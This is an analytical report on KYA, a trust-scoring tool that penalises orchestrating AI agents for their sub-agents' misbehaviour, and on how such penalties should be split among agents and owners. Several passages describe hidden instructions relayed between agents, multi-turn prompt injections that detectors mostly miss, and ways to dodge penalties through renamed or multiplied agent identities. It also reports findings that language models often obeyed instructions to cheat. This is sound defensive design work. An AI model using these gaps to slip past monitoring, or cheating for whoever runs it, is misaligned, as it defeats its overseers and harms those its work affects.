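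Suppose KYA's deductions faded at that rate and the Triage Agent's sub-agents produced forbidden-tool signals at regular intervals.

| Interval between signals | What happens to the Triage Agent |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Trust never falls below 44, so the agent stays neutral |
| 7 days | Risky from the 5th signal, but trust never falls below about 30 |
| 1 day | Risky at the 4th signal and blocked at the 14th |

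Without recovery, the agent that produced one signal a month would be blocked within a year. An orchestrator that handles thousands of applications a month will probably collect an occasional signal, so if recovery were slow, almost any busy orchestrator would eventually fall into a low bucket. If recovery were very fast, the counter would reflect little more than the past few hours.

It is also unclear where recovery stops. Quadri describes signals that lower trust but none that raise it, so if recovery ends at the starting score of 50, no agent can reach the trusted bucket, which begins at 75. If recovery continues beyond 50, an agent can become trusted by doing nothing. In either case, time alone restores the score. The Triage Agent could recover its score during a month out of service even if the bank had not changed the route by which hidden instructions reached the Risk Review Agent.

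### Which counter falls

Quadri gives two accounts of which agents KYA penalizes. In one passage, orchestrator A calls sub-agents B, C and D, and if any of them misbehaves, KYA debits A's counter, "not B's, C's, or D's". In the description of the export incident, KYA debits both the Risk Review Agent and the Triage Agent.

The two accounts give the same timeline for the Triage Agent but different ones for the Risk Review Agent. If the penalty applies only to the orchestrator, the Risk Review Agent still has a score of 50 after twelve attempts to use a forbidden tool. Another department's orchestrator could check that score, find nothing wrong and start sending it work. If the penalty applies to both, anyone who might call the sub-agent can see the problem in its score, but a single event removes 6 points from the fleet instead of 3.

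The evidence slightly favours the version in which both the sub-agent and the orchestrator are penalised. Quadri load-tested operations called "actor-mirror writes", which suggests that KYA records a signal against the agent that misbehaved and then copies it to the actor. But this is a guess from the name, and the published attack results include only the orchestrator's counter.

By default, KYA sets the actor key to the agent's own key. Quadri says this makes attribution work without any setup by the customer, but taken literally, it would make attribution fail. If the Risk Review Agent misbehaves and its own key becomes the actor key, KYA deducts the points from that agent and leaves the Triage Agent at 50, which is the outcome the tag is supposed to prevent.

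Copying the hook's key into the actor field by default makes sense if the hook belongs to the orchestrator. Suppose the Triage Agent starts the Risk Review Agent inside its own session, and a developer has attached a single hook to that session under the key "triage". The hook would report everything in the session under that key, including the sub-agent's misbehaviour, so the default would penalise the Triage Agent. This explanation fits one of the test results, in which the orchestrator was not penalised when the default was switched off. But if the Risk Review Agent ran as a separate service with its own hook, the same default would penalise the Risk Review Agent.

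In the loan log example, each of the Triage Agent's calls has the actor key "triage". An operator who sets the key explicitly like this doesn't have to depend on where the hooks are.

Longer chains need a further rule. Suppose the Risk Review Agent calls another agent to fetch credit files, and that agent leaks one. The actor key could identify either the Risk Review Agent, which made the call, or the Triage Agent, which started the work. Quadri explains the debit only for an orchestrator and the sub-agents below it, not for an agent in the middle. Quadri also compares the tag to baggage, a web standard for passing labels between programs along with a request. A system that passed the original orchestrator's key down the chain this way could debit the Triage Agent however many agents lay in between, but it would need a second label to debit the Risk Review Agent too.

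Some signals may not include an actor key. The package page from Veldt Labs shows how to run several automated judges on an agent's answer and turn their verdicts into deductions. The sample code has no actor key, and the developer names the agent that should lose points. A bank that followed this example to check the Risk Review Agent's answers would apparently have to add a second line of code to deduct points from the Triage Agent too.

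A bank can safely test its own installation by instructing a sub-agent to call a dummy tool that is not on its permitted list, then checking which counters fall. It should run the test with the sub-agent inside the orchestrator's session, as a separate service, and with another agent between it and the orchestrator, because the default behavior could differ among these setups.

### What a low score prevents

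A deduction matters only if something uses the counter. Quadri says that KYA's gates, the checks that allow or refuse an agent's actions, produce signals but do not use the agent's misbehaviour record when deciding. This is meant to avoid a feedback loop in which past misbehaviour causes the software to refuse legitimate actions later.

However, the package's minimum trust score for an action, as in the budget example, does something very similar. Veldt Labs described this function on the page it published with the first release, so it is not a later policy change.

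KYA's built-in gates may ignore the misbehaviour score, while a developer can choose to add a check on trust. These can be consistent in a narrow sense, because KYA keeps the score separate from the trust counter. But the same signals affect both numbers, so a forbidden-tool attempt on Monday can lower the trust counter and block a legitimate action on Tuesday, which the separation was supposed to prevent.

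Refusals could also lower the score that caused them. Suppose the Triage Agent has a score of 44 and needs 45 to request an override. If the bank recorded each refusal as an action vetoed by a governance rule, each attempt would lower the score by another 2 points. If the agent kept retrying, it would fall into the blocked bucket after 15 refusals, with no new misbehaviour by any agent. The bank could prevent this by leaving refusals for low trust out of the signals.

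The bucket names are a poor guide to what an agent may do. Quadri does not say that KYA stops an agent in the blocked bucket from running. The threshold of 45 in the sample code falls inside the neutral bucket, so an orchestrator can lose a permission while still labeled neutral. At that threshold, the Triage Agent would lose the permission after two forbidden-tool attempts by its sub-agents or one data leak.

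Operators should therefore set a separate threshold for each action. The Triage Agent is the only route to the other three agents in the loan fleet. If the bank required a score of 45 for everything the Triage Agent does, one leak by one sub-agent would stop all lending. If it required 45 only for overrides, the agent could keep sending applications for identity and sanctions checks while someone investigated the leak.

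### What the attack tests establish

Quadri tested the debit by simulating the edge-agent attack by Liang and colleagues, working from its published description because the original code was not yet public. The attacker controlled the edge agents, and the planted instructions passed through several agents. The orchestrators produced no signals without KYA's attribution, but with it the orchestrator's counter fell at the first malicious call, and the orchestrator was rated risky at the 4th and blocked at the 12th.

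Anyone can calculate those two numbers from the starting score, the deduction and the bucket limits, without running an attack. A faulty sub-agent that produced one forbidden-tool signal per call would give the same result. The simulation therefore confirms that the tag reached the right counter and that the software subtracted 3 points each time. This is worth checking in new software, but the simulation doesn't show how often a real attack would produce a signal.

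Some attacks would produce no runtime penalty. In the payslip fraud, no agent tries anything forbidden, so the Triage Agent's counter could stay at 50 no matter how many bad loans result.

KYA's results on attacks against individual agents give a rough idea of how much it misses. Quadri tested it with 1,200 hostile prompts, mostly from PyRIT and Garak, two collections of automated attacks on language models. KYA blocked or flagged 1,068 of them, or 89%. When KYA flags an action, it records a violation, which is enough to lower a trust score, but it lets the action proceed and so doesn't prevent harm. The missed attacks were mainly prompt injections spread over several turns of a conversation. An attacker who used only that method would probably trigger far fewer deductions than the 89% suggests. The prompts also came largely from published templates, and Quadri expects the miss rate to be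 higher in practice.

Quadri also says that attribution fails if either the delegation premium or the runtime debit is switched off. The results support this only for the debit.

| Mechanisms in use | When the orchestrator becomes risky |
|---|---|
| Premium and debit | 4th forbidden-tool signal |
| Debit only | 4th forbidden-tool signal |
| Premium only | Never, because the counter does not move |

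The premium makes no difference here because it never affects the trust counter. It may still be useful, since it puts the Triage Agent in the review queue before any attack. But Quadri reports no test of whether a reviewer who saw that score would have prevented the attack.

The control run with clean, newly created sub-agents tested the observation gate, which applies only to the premium. The runtime debit needs a signal, and sub-agents that never produce one cannot lower anyone's trust, so the control provides almost no evidence about wrongful deductions. A harder control would use honest sub-agents that occasionally trip an alarm, for instance by calling a tool that an engineer recently renamed.

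To test attribution evasion, Quadri constructed cases in which an ordinary system would penalise only the misbehaving sub-agent. With the actor key in use, the orchestrator's counter "moved correctly" in 100% of them. Switching off the default brought the evasion back, which shows that the tag, and not some other part of KYA, had prevented it.

Quadri does not give the number of cases, which makes the 100% harder to interpret. With 10 independent cases, a method that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing them all. But for software that follows fixed rules, the variety of cases matters more than the number. A thousand cases in which the sub-agent shares its orchestrator's session would not show whether the method works for sub-agents that run as separate services.

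"Correctly" also has a limited meaning in this test. Quadri decided in advance that the orchestrator was responsible, and the software then applied the deduction to the agent named in the actor field. The test did not check whether KYA could distinguish an orchestrator that had exploited its sub-agents from one that an edge agent had deceived, and the debit is not designed to do so. A more informative experiment would run the original attack on working agents and count both the successful attacks that led to no deduction and the deductions that followed harmless runs.

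### A separate score for misbehaviour

Besides the trust counter, KYA calculates a misbehaviour score, which rises with each signal and adds to an agent's static risk score. It counts signals over a period that is 24 hours by default:

misbehaviour score = min(50, sum over kinds of signal of w × log₂(1 + c))

Here c is the number of signals of one kind and w is the weight of that kind. The logarithm makes each repeat count for less than the one before. With a weight of 1, a single signal scores 1, three score 2, seven score 3 and fifty score about 5.7. This is meant to stop a very active agent from reaching the maximum through volume alone.

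According to Quadri, the formula rewards breadth over depth, so that one forbidden-tool attempt and one leak of personal data look more suspicious than ten forbidden-tool attempts. With equal weights, the formula gives the opposite result:

ten signals of one kind: log₂(11) ≈ 3.46

one signal of each of two kinds: log₂(2) + log₂(2) = 2

Three repeats of one signal score the same as two different signals, and four or more score higher. When the total number of signals is the same, the formula favours breadth. Five signals of each of two kinds score about 5.17, compared with 3.46 for ten of one kind.

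The example would be right if a leak had more than about 2.46 times the weight of a forbidden-tool attempt, because one of each would then outscore ten forbidden-tool attempts. Quadri does not publish the weights for this score. If they matched the trust deductions of 3 and 10, the totals would be 13 and about 10.4, so the example would hold. But the leak would contribute 10 of the 13 points, so the result would owe more to the seriousness of leaks than to the variety of misbehaviour. A designer who wanted variety itself to matter could cap each kind of signal's contribution at slightly less than twice its weight. Two different signals with equal weights would then outscore any number of repeats of one.

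In support of the score, Quadri reports a 24-hour test in which Garak attacked a fleet of 40 agents and signals clustered around the attack times. The clustering suggests that the detectors respond to attacks, but it doesn't show whether ten repeats of one signal should count for more or less than two different signals.

The misbehaviour score and the trust counter can differ widely for the same agent. Suppose both give forbidden-tool signals a weight of 3, and the Triage Agent's sub-agents produce 12 such signals in a day. The Triage Agent's trust falls to 14, and it is blocked. If KYA counted the same signals towards the agent's misbehaviour score, that score would be about 11 and would raise its total risk from 61 to 72, which is still high but below the critical threshold of 85. Reaching that threshold would take 255 signals. A day after the last signal, the misbehaviour score would return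 to zero, while the trust counter might still be recovering.

The Triage Agent's risk score might not rise. Quadri describes the orchestrator's penalty as a deduction from its trust counter and does not say that the sub-agent's signals also enter the orchestrator's misbehaviour score. If they don't, an operator whose dashboard shows only total risk would still see a risk score of 61 for the Triage Agent after its trust fell to 14.

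## How should the penalty be divided between orchestrator, sub-agent and owner?

Under the rule Quadri states for KYA, a sub-agent's misbehaviour lowers the orchestrator's trust score, not the sub-agent's. A bank could instead penalise only the agent that acted, only the agent that delegated, both in full, each according to its share of control or fault, or the owner (the person or company that deploys the agents). The penalty can be a deduction from a trust score or a monetary charge.

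Whether it matters how a fine is divided depends on who owns the agents. The bank owns the whole loan fleet, so fines on the Triage Agent and the Risk Review Agent would come out of the same account. Dividing trust points between them still matters, because the points determine which agent loses a permission. If an outside vendor ran the Risk Review Agent, how the fine was divided would matter too.

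### Arguments for and against each rule

Charging only the agent that acted requires the least evidence, since even a poor log usually records which agent that was. It is also reasonable when the sub-agent had a fault that its callers could not have seen. But the sub-agent may exist for only one task, while the orchestrator that will choose its replacement loses nothing. The rule can also punish an innocent party. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) describes an agent that harms its user by ordering the wrong thing from an honest merchant, which is paid and delivers exactly what was ordered. Because the merchant acted last, the rule could charge it for the agent's mistake.

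Charging only the orchestrator puts the penalty on the agent that will decide how to delegate next time. It can switch to another sub-agent, narrow the task or check the work. The user also has a single agent to hold responsible, however many others worked on the task. The main objection, raised in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, is that an orchestrator has authority over its sub-agents but sees little of their reasoning. The rule also leaves the sub-agent's record clean, so its provider has little reason to fix the sub-agent.

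Charging the orchestrator and the sub-agent each for the full harm makes sense when either could have prevented it. Each then has as much incentive to prevent the harm as if it alone were responsible. But the charges add up to twice the harm, which can make both agents too cautious.

Dividing the charge by control or fault seems the fairest rule, because an agent that only forwarded a message is charged less than one that leaked a file. It is also the hardest to apply. Current models find the faulty step in a long run less than half the time, and the rule requires knowing how much each agent contributed as well as which one was at fault. Sharing the charge also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose the orchestrator could spend 6 on a precaution that prevents 10 of expected harm. If it is charged for only half the harm, the precaution saves it 5, so it won't take it. A sub-agent charged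 for the other half won't take a similar precaution either.

An owner usually has money and can change an agent's instructions, tools and permissions. Charging the owner also works when no agent was at fault, as with the four loans that together exceeded the bank's limit for one borrower. It also fits the company-law precedent in *Distributional AGI Safety*. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes financial infrastructure for AI agents, objects that owners who pay for everything will control their agents tightly and so limit what the agents can do. A bank might consider tight control an advantage. A bigger drawback is that charging the owner does not show which agent to restrict.

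### How much of the harm the orchestrator must bear

Suppose an orchestrator can use either of two sub-agents for a task, and a failure by either does harm of 100.

| Sub-agent | Price | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2 | 10% | 10 | 12 |
| Safer | 5 | 1% | 1 | 6 |

The safer sub-agent costs everyone together half as much. But if the rule charges only sub-agents, and they can't pay, the orchestrator compares a price of 2 with a price of 5 and picks the risky one. If the orchestrator instead bears a share s of the harm, its expected costs are:

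risky: 2 + 10s

safer: 5 + s

The safer sub-agent is cheaper for the orchestrator when 9s is more than 3, where s is the orchestrator's share of the harm, so that share must be more than a third.

If sub-agents can pay the penalty, the orchestrator would pick the safer one even if nobody charged the orchestrator directly, because the risky one would have to raise its price from 2 to 12 to break even, and the safer one only from 5 to 6. If each sub-agent had only 20 to lose, the prices would rise to 4 and 5.2, and the orchestrator would still pick the risky one. For it to pick the safer one, the orchestrator and the sub-agent together have to be able to pay more than a third of the penalty. Charging sub-agents works only if they set their own prices. A trust deduction does not make a sub-agent more expensive to use, so in the bank's fleet the charge has to affect the orchestrator or the people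 who configure it.

The one-third figure applies only to these prices and risks. If the safer sub-agent cost 10, it would still be the better choice overall, with a total of 11 against 12, but the orchestrator would pick it only if it bore more than eight-ninths of the harm. Only an orchestrator that bears all the harm will choose correctly however close the two totals are.

The required share also rises if the orchestrator can check the work. Suppose a check costs 0.4 and catches half of all failures before they do harm.

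| Share of harm the orchestrator bears | Its cheapest option | Total cost, including all harm |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8% | Risky sub-agent, no check | 12 |
| 8% to 65% | Risky sub-agent, with check | 7.4 |
| 65% to 80% | Safer sub-agent, no check | 6 |
| 80% to 100% | Safer sub-agent, with check | 5.9 |

An orchestrator that bears half the harm picks the safer sub-agent if it has no way to check the work. Once it can check, it picks the risky one and checks its work, which costs the orchestrator 4.9 instead of 5.5. If a bank set the share at a half so that orchestrators would pick safer sub-agents, adding a checking tool would undo that effect.

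Charges can also be too high. Suppose the bank charges each agent for the full harm and the sub-agent passes its charge on through its price. The orchestrator then effectively pays 200 for harm of 100. Using the safer sub-agent with a check now costs the orchestrator 6.4. If a third sub-agent charges 6.2 and never fails, the orchestrator will use that one, spending an extra 0.8 to avoid 0.5 of expected harm. If the task were worth only 6, the orchestrator would turn it down, even though it could be done at a total cost of 5.9.

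A charge above the harm is reasonable if some failures go undetected. A bank that detects half of them can charge 200 for each one it detects, which has the same average effect as charging 100 for every failure. The correct multiplier is 1 divided by the detection rate, so the bank has to estimate how many failures it misses. If the charge is in trust points, increasing it also has a limited effect, because KYA's counter cannot fall below zero and an agent that has already lost every permission that depends on trust loses nothing more from further deductions.

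### How people divide blame

Experiments suggest that people often put too little of the penalty on the delegator. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, give 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two players, or let B decide. One of the other two players, chosen at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group. These deductions measured whom the players held responsible. In another version, A could delegate the choice to a die with a 40% chance of an unfair result.

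| How the unfair division came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B hardly changed the total punishment, but A's share fell from 85% to 25%. If a bank divided a charge of 100 in the same way, the orchestrator would bear 25, which is too little to make it pick the safer sub-agent in the example above.

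The students who played A took advantage of this. When they could be punished, 56% of them delegated, compared with 17% when they could not. Delegating was the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for dividing the points fairly and 4.73 for dividing them unfairly. When another group played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five. The players who could punish did not punish delegators more harshly over time.

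Bartling and Fischbacher also tested a formula that resembles the rule of charging by control, measuring how much each player's action raised the probability of the unfair division. Most people expected A and B to make similar choices, so delegating to B hardly raised the probability, and the formula assigned 2% of the responsibility to A and 98% to B. It predicted punishment better than formulas based on the outcome or on the players' intentions. An orchestrator that replaced a sub-agent with a 1% failure rate with one that failed 10% of the time would have raised the probability of failure much more than A raised the probability of the unfair division, so by the same reasoning it would bear a larger share.

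Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found a smaller shift in blame. Sixty-four people played in groups of four. The first player could divide $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to do so to an intermediary, and another player could then reduce the first player's earnings. First players who kept the whole $10 lost $5.22 on average. Those who sold the right for $10, which also left the poorer player with nothing, lost $4.30. The intermediary had no money left to divide in that case, yet its presence still reduced the punishment by 18%. Coffman reports a reduction even with completely passive intermediaries. In another version of the game, which involved taking money instead of selling the right to divide it, the average punishment for a $10 profit was $4.08 without an intermediary and $3.67 with one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

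People may be blamed less for a mistake when they delegate to a machine than when they delegate to a person. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm with a similar error rate. The person affected could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth 4 euros. After a wrong answer, people who had used their own answers received an average of 8.53 units, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received 12.96. Delegating to a person made little difference, at 8.26 units compared with 7.29.

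This seems to conflict with the Zurich results, where delegating to a person gave A more protection than delegating to a die, possibly because the Zurich delegates chose to be unfair, while the delegates in the puzzle experiment made honest mistakes. The evidence about machines is also fairly weak, because the result for the algorithm only just reached statistical significance and Feier and colleagues report no direct test of whether it differed from the result for human delegates. Participants did not delegate significantly more often to the algorithm, so they may not have expected the leniency.

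In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found in three studies that people who attribute a mind to an AI system blame it more for wrongdoing, and warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. If a committee at the bank divides blame by instinct, it could therefore be too easy on whoever delegated the work, which is a reason to set the rule before an incident.

### Five proposals

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human for new authority. Each agent then answers to the one that hired it. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's failure harms A, then A can claim from B even though C was at fault, and B can claim from C. An orchestrator that accepts liability on these terms bears all the harm, so in the example above it would use the safer sub-agent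 and check its work.

An agent with no money could accept any liability without risk, so Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to deposit a bond before they start work. A delegator that disputes the result would have to deposit a matching bond, and a panel of human experts or AI agents would settle disputes that software could not. If agents stop to ask for approval too often, their overseers may start to approve requests without reading them. The paper therefore recommends strict firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, and less friction for routine work.

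RAILS, a system proposed by de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, sets out a procedure for deciding who pays. Before work begins, the parties sign a document that specifies the task, the forbidden actions and the evidence they will accept. Afterwards, a panel of verifiers examines the evidence, including records of further delegation. The panel can include automated checks, language models and human arbiters. The system combines their verdicts into a decision that assigns fault and estimates the loss. It can then withhold a fee, take collateral or lower an agent's reputation, but no significant payment may be based on evidence below the standard the parties agreed.

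If the Triage Agent and the Risk Review Agent signed such a document for each handover, the bank could see whether a mistake was in the request or in the work. The bank would still depend on the verifiers' judgement to assign fault.

Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, replaces that judgement with a formula. Each handover has a delegation degree, α, between 0 and 1, for the fraction of decision-making authority that passes to the next agent. A sub-agent is accountable for the authority it received and did not pass on:

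share of sub-agent j = α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

The last agent passes nothing on, so its share is the product of all the degrees. Suppose the Triage Agent hands 80% of its authority to the Risk Review Agent, which hands 50% of what it received to an agent that fetches credit files. The Risk Review Agent and the credit-file agent each get a share of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Sun states that the shares add up to 1, but these add up to 0.8 because the formula leaves out the 0.2 that the Triage Agent kept. Adding a share of 1 − α₁ for the first delegator would correct this.

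Even with that correction, the result is almost the opposite of KYA's rule. An orchestrator that hands over all its authority has no accountability left, so it would pick the risky sub-agent. But Sun limits delegation in dangerous situations, for example to 70% for severely ill intensive-care patients. The delegator would then keep 30% of the accountability, just under the one-third needed in the first version of the example.

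A partial degree also has no clear meaning for a yes-or-no decision. A fund manager can follow an adviser's recommendation for 70% of a portfolio, but a bank can't override 70% of a loan refusal. Sun has planned experiments in medicine, finance and education but has not yet reported results.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) suggest that when AI agents operate people's accounts on online platforms, liability should fall on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk. The company that provides the agent would be liable for actions the user did not authorise, the platform for negligent login security, and the user for malicious instructions or for knowingly overriding a warning. They acknowledge that their economic model does not lead to a single liability rule.

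Under this principle, the penalty for the backlog of forty loans would fall on the bank's staff, who could have withdrawn the override permission with almost no effort. The principle is harder to apply to the payslip fraud. The vendor of the Document Verification Agent may be best placed to prevent the fraud, the Triage Agent to monitor the summaries, and the bank to control what a false summary can lead to. Choosing among them requires comparing costs. In the incentive example, the orchestrator can prevent 9 of expected harm by spending 3 more on the safer sub-agent. If the risky sub-agent's provider could make it equally safe for 1, penalizing the provider would be better.

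Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the idea that an independent agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. An agent that receives a result is free to reject it, so it is responsible for what it accepts. Burgess holds the language model responsible for responding to a prompt and the agent responsible for acting on the reply. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for it, and the end user has final responsibility for using the system at all. Burgess thus explains why each party might be held responsible, but not how large each one's share of the penalty should be. He expects most complicated cases to end in a compromise between several parties, and thinks the balance of blame could shift if someone ran the agents under negligent policies.

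### When the orchestrator was deceived

Strict charging penalizes the orchestrator whenever its sub-agent causes harm, however careful the orchestrator was. Fault-based charging penalizes the orchestrator only if it was careless, meaning that it skipped a precaution worth taking. KYA's deduction is strict because nobody examines what the orchestrator knew.

Strict and fault-based charging can lead to the same precautions. In the example with the check, an orchestrator that uses the safer sub-agent and checks its work has an expected cost of 5.9 under strict charging. Its expected cost is 5.4 under fault-based charging, because it is not charged for failures that the check misses. Any less careful option has an expected cost of at least 6.

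However, fault-based charging works only if the bank requires the right precautions. If it required only the safer sub-agent, the orchestrator would skip the check. The orchestrator would also take on too many tasks. It would accept a task worth 5.6 because its own cost is 5.4, although the total cost, including harm to others, is 5.9. Strict charging avoids both problems because the orchestrator pays for whatever harm remains.

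In the payslip fraud, a false summary misled the Triage Agent into requesting an override. Burgess would hold the agent responsible, because an agent should reject false results from its tools. That is reasonable if the agent can detect that they are false. Suppose one summary in 1,000 is false, each false summary costs the bank 100, and comparing summaries with the original payslips would catch half of the false ones. The comparison then saves 0.05 per application on average. Skipping it is careless if the comparison costs 0.01, but not if it costs 0.50 or if the Triage Agent can't access the original.

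Under a fault-based rule, fault should therefore depend on what the orchestrator could easily have found out, as well as what it knew. Otherwise, a designer could protect an orchestrator from charges by giving it shorter summaries with fewer warning signs. Strict charging does not have this loophole, but it can penalize the wrong party. If the Triage Agent could not check anything, deducting points from it cannot make it more careful. A charge might lead the bank to redesign the handover, but then the bank should bear the charge directly.

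The next false summary may mislead the Triage Agent too, so the bank has good reason to immediately suspend the agent's permission to request overrides, whether or not the agent was careless. RAILS keeps a settlement provisional until the evidence is sufficient and the time for appeals has passed, and the bank could treat trust points the same way. It would deduct the points immediately and restore them if the log showed that the Triage Agent had no practical way to detect the deception. The suspension would continue until someone fixed the route the false summary took.

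### How a charge reaches someone who can respond

A language model does not receive its trust score unless a developer puts the score in its prompt. A deduction therefore has an effect only through the software, other agents or people that use the score.

Software can also respond to the charge directly if a developer builds it into the rule for choosing sub-agents. The rule would add the expected charge to each sub-agent's price, giving totals of 12 (2 + 10) and 6 (5 + 1), and choose the safer sub-agent because its total is lower. This works without giving the software any preference about its score, but the developer needs to estimate how often each sub-agent fails.

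*The Agent Economy* proposes that agents stake cryptocurrency, which they would lose if they caused harm. In the bank's case, the bank would still have to provide the money. A stake ensures that some money is available and limits how much the owner can lose. In the first version of the example, the orchestrator would still pick the risky sub-agent if its owner had only 20 at stake. The owner would need more than 33 at stake to change that.

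Insurance can also make the owner bear some of the penalty. *The Agent Economy* describes a scheme in which an insurer compensates the victim and then tries to recover the money from the owner, the auditors or the agent's stake. The paper recommends making owners liable at first and moving gradually towards insurance and stakes. An insurance premium can influence the owner before any harm occurs, but only if the insurer can tell a risky configuration from a safe one. If the premium were the same for both sub-agents in the example, the owner would save money by using the risky one.

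In a large company, a fine may not affect the people who made the decision. Suppose a bank's credit department configures the Triage Agent and its fraud department configures the Document Verification Agent. A fine paid from the bank's general budget would give neither department much reason to change anything. The bank could instead bill the department that granted the override permission, or require that department to justify the permission before restoring it.

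The right person to charge is also sometimes someone other than the agent's user. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to arrange speaking opportunities and meetings at Davos. The agent contacts people, negotiates and commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. The paper argues that the user should be liable only if they controlled or knowingly approved how the agent did the task, and that a general request for meetings does not authorise such a large commitment. The developer, the provider of the tools or the company that deployed the agent may be liable if it allowed the agent to negotiate without a spending limit or a confirmation step.

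The same reasoning would protect the bank's underwriter, who starts each loan application but cannot change the agents' permissions. *Agents of Chaos* recommends that builders and deployers state what human oversight exists and what it can realistically achieve. If the bank had stated that the underwriter sees only the final result, it could hardly blame the underwriter for missing a false summary.

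People who give an agent its goals can have more influence than their instructions suggest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked participants to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program.

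| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose the examples that trained the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, produced similar results. The dial let people profit from false reports without specifying a lie. A rule that penalized only the agent that acted, in this case the program, would impose no penalty on the person who set the dial to maximum profit.

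Later experiments used written instructions and language models. In the die-roll task, people did not ask machines to cheat more often than they asked other people to, and in a task about paying tax the difference was small. But when the instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases and the models in roughly 60% to 95%. Newer models than those tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) may comply less often, though a principal still cannot count on a machine to refuse as many people did.

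Köbis and colleagues also let participants choose an agent based on its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Similarly, a low public trust score may attract customers when a sub-agent's dishonesty benefits the person who hires it and harms someone else, unless the hirer also bears the harm.

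The people who write an agent's instructions can help prevent this. The researchers tried adding several kinds of warning to the models' instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting the die roll did more than general reminders about honesty, and it worked best at the end of the user's message. Such a ban has to be written separately for each task, which makes it hard to apply across a large system. It would be an easy precaution for a bank with one loan fleet, and the sub-agents cannot be expected to take it for themselves.

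## How can these penalties be gamed, and whom do they punish wrongly?

An orchestrator can escape a penalty if it returns under a new name, if another agent stands between it and the sub-agent that misbehaves, or if nobody records the misbehaviour. A careful orchestrator can also lose trust because an attacker provoked one of its sub-agents, or because it handles so much work that false alarms add up. Many remedies for one of these problems make another worse.

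### Returning under a new name

KYA's trust counter starts at 50, so any agent with a lower score would gain from a new name. If the Triage Agent falls to 14 and an engineer registers the same configuration as "Triage 2", the score rises by 36 points. KYA's check for altered configurations would not link the two agents, because Quadri includes the agent's name among the 18 settings used to compute the hash. A second hash that left out names and descriptions would catch an exact copy, but changing one word of the instructions would defeat it.

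KYA also lets a developer record which agent a new one derives from. When the original agent's risk score rises, a direct copy's static score rises by 8 points, a copy of that copy's by 4, and the next generation's by 2. But recording this is optional, and Quadri describes this inheritance for static risk but not for trust. A vendor may not even need to rename a blocked sub-agent, because KYA keeps each customer's trust counters separate, so a sub-agent that one bank has blocked starts with a trust score of 50 at the next bank.

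Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem with a game in which strangers meet in pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing. If players can't change their names, everyone can keep cooperating, because others see a cheater's record and cheat in return. If new names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and meet trusting strangers again.

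In theory, players could deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating for good after a single offense, but one malicious player or one mistake would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept bad treatment at first. Distrust of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable when players can easily take new names.

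In KYA, dues would mean a lower starting score. If new agents started at 15, the lowest score outside the blocked bucket, an agent at 14 would gain only 1 point by changing its name. But if trust recovered by 1 point a day, a perfectly safe new agent would need 30 days to reach 45, the score that Veldt Labs' sample code requires for changing a budget.

Friedman and Resnick also consider charging a fee for each new name, but this keeps out honest participants who would gain less than the fee. Their other proposal is an authority that gives each person only one identifier per community, without revealing who the person is. For AI agents, it would make more sense to tie identifiers to owners, since a company can create any number of agents. The company's record would then carry over from one agent to the next, but all the companies would have to trust the same registry.

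Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that without such an authority, a large network of strangers has no practical way to stop one participant from posing as many. If newcomers have to solve a computing puzzle, an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 100 members. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computers to create as many identities as it likes. Vouching fails if the vouchers collude. For example, if a bank accepted any agent that three existing agents vouched for, three colluding agents could admit an unlimited number of fakes.

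Extra identities help even an agent with a clean record. Twelve forbidden-tool signals would block one orchestrator, but if its owner spread the same work over twelve identities, each would lose only 3 points and end at 47. A bank can prevent this in its own fleet by controlling who registers agents and adding up the signals for each owner.

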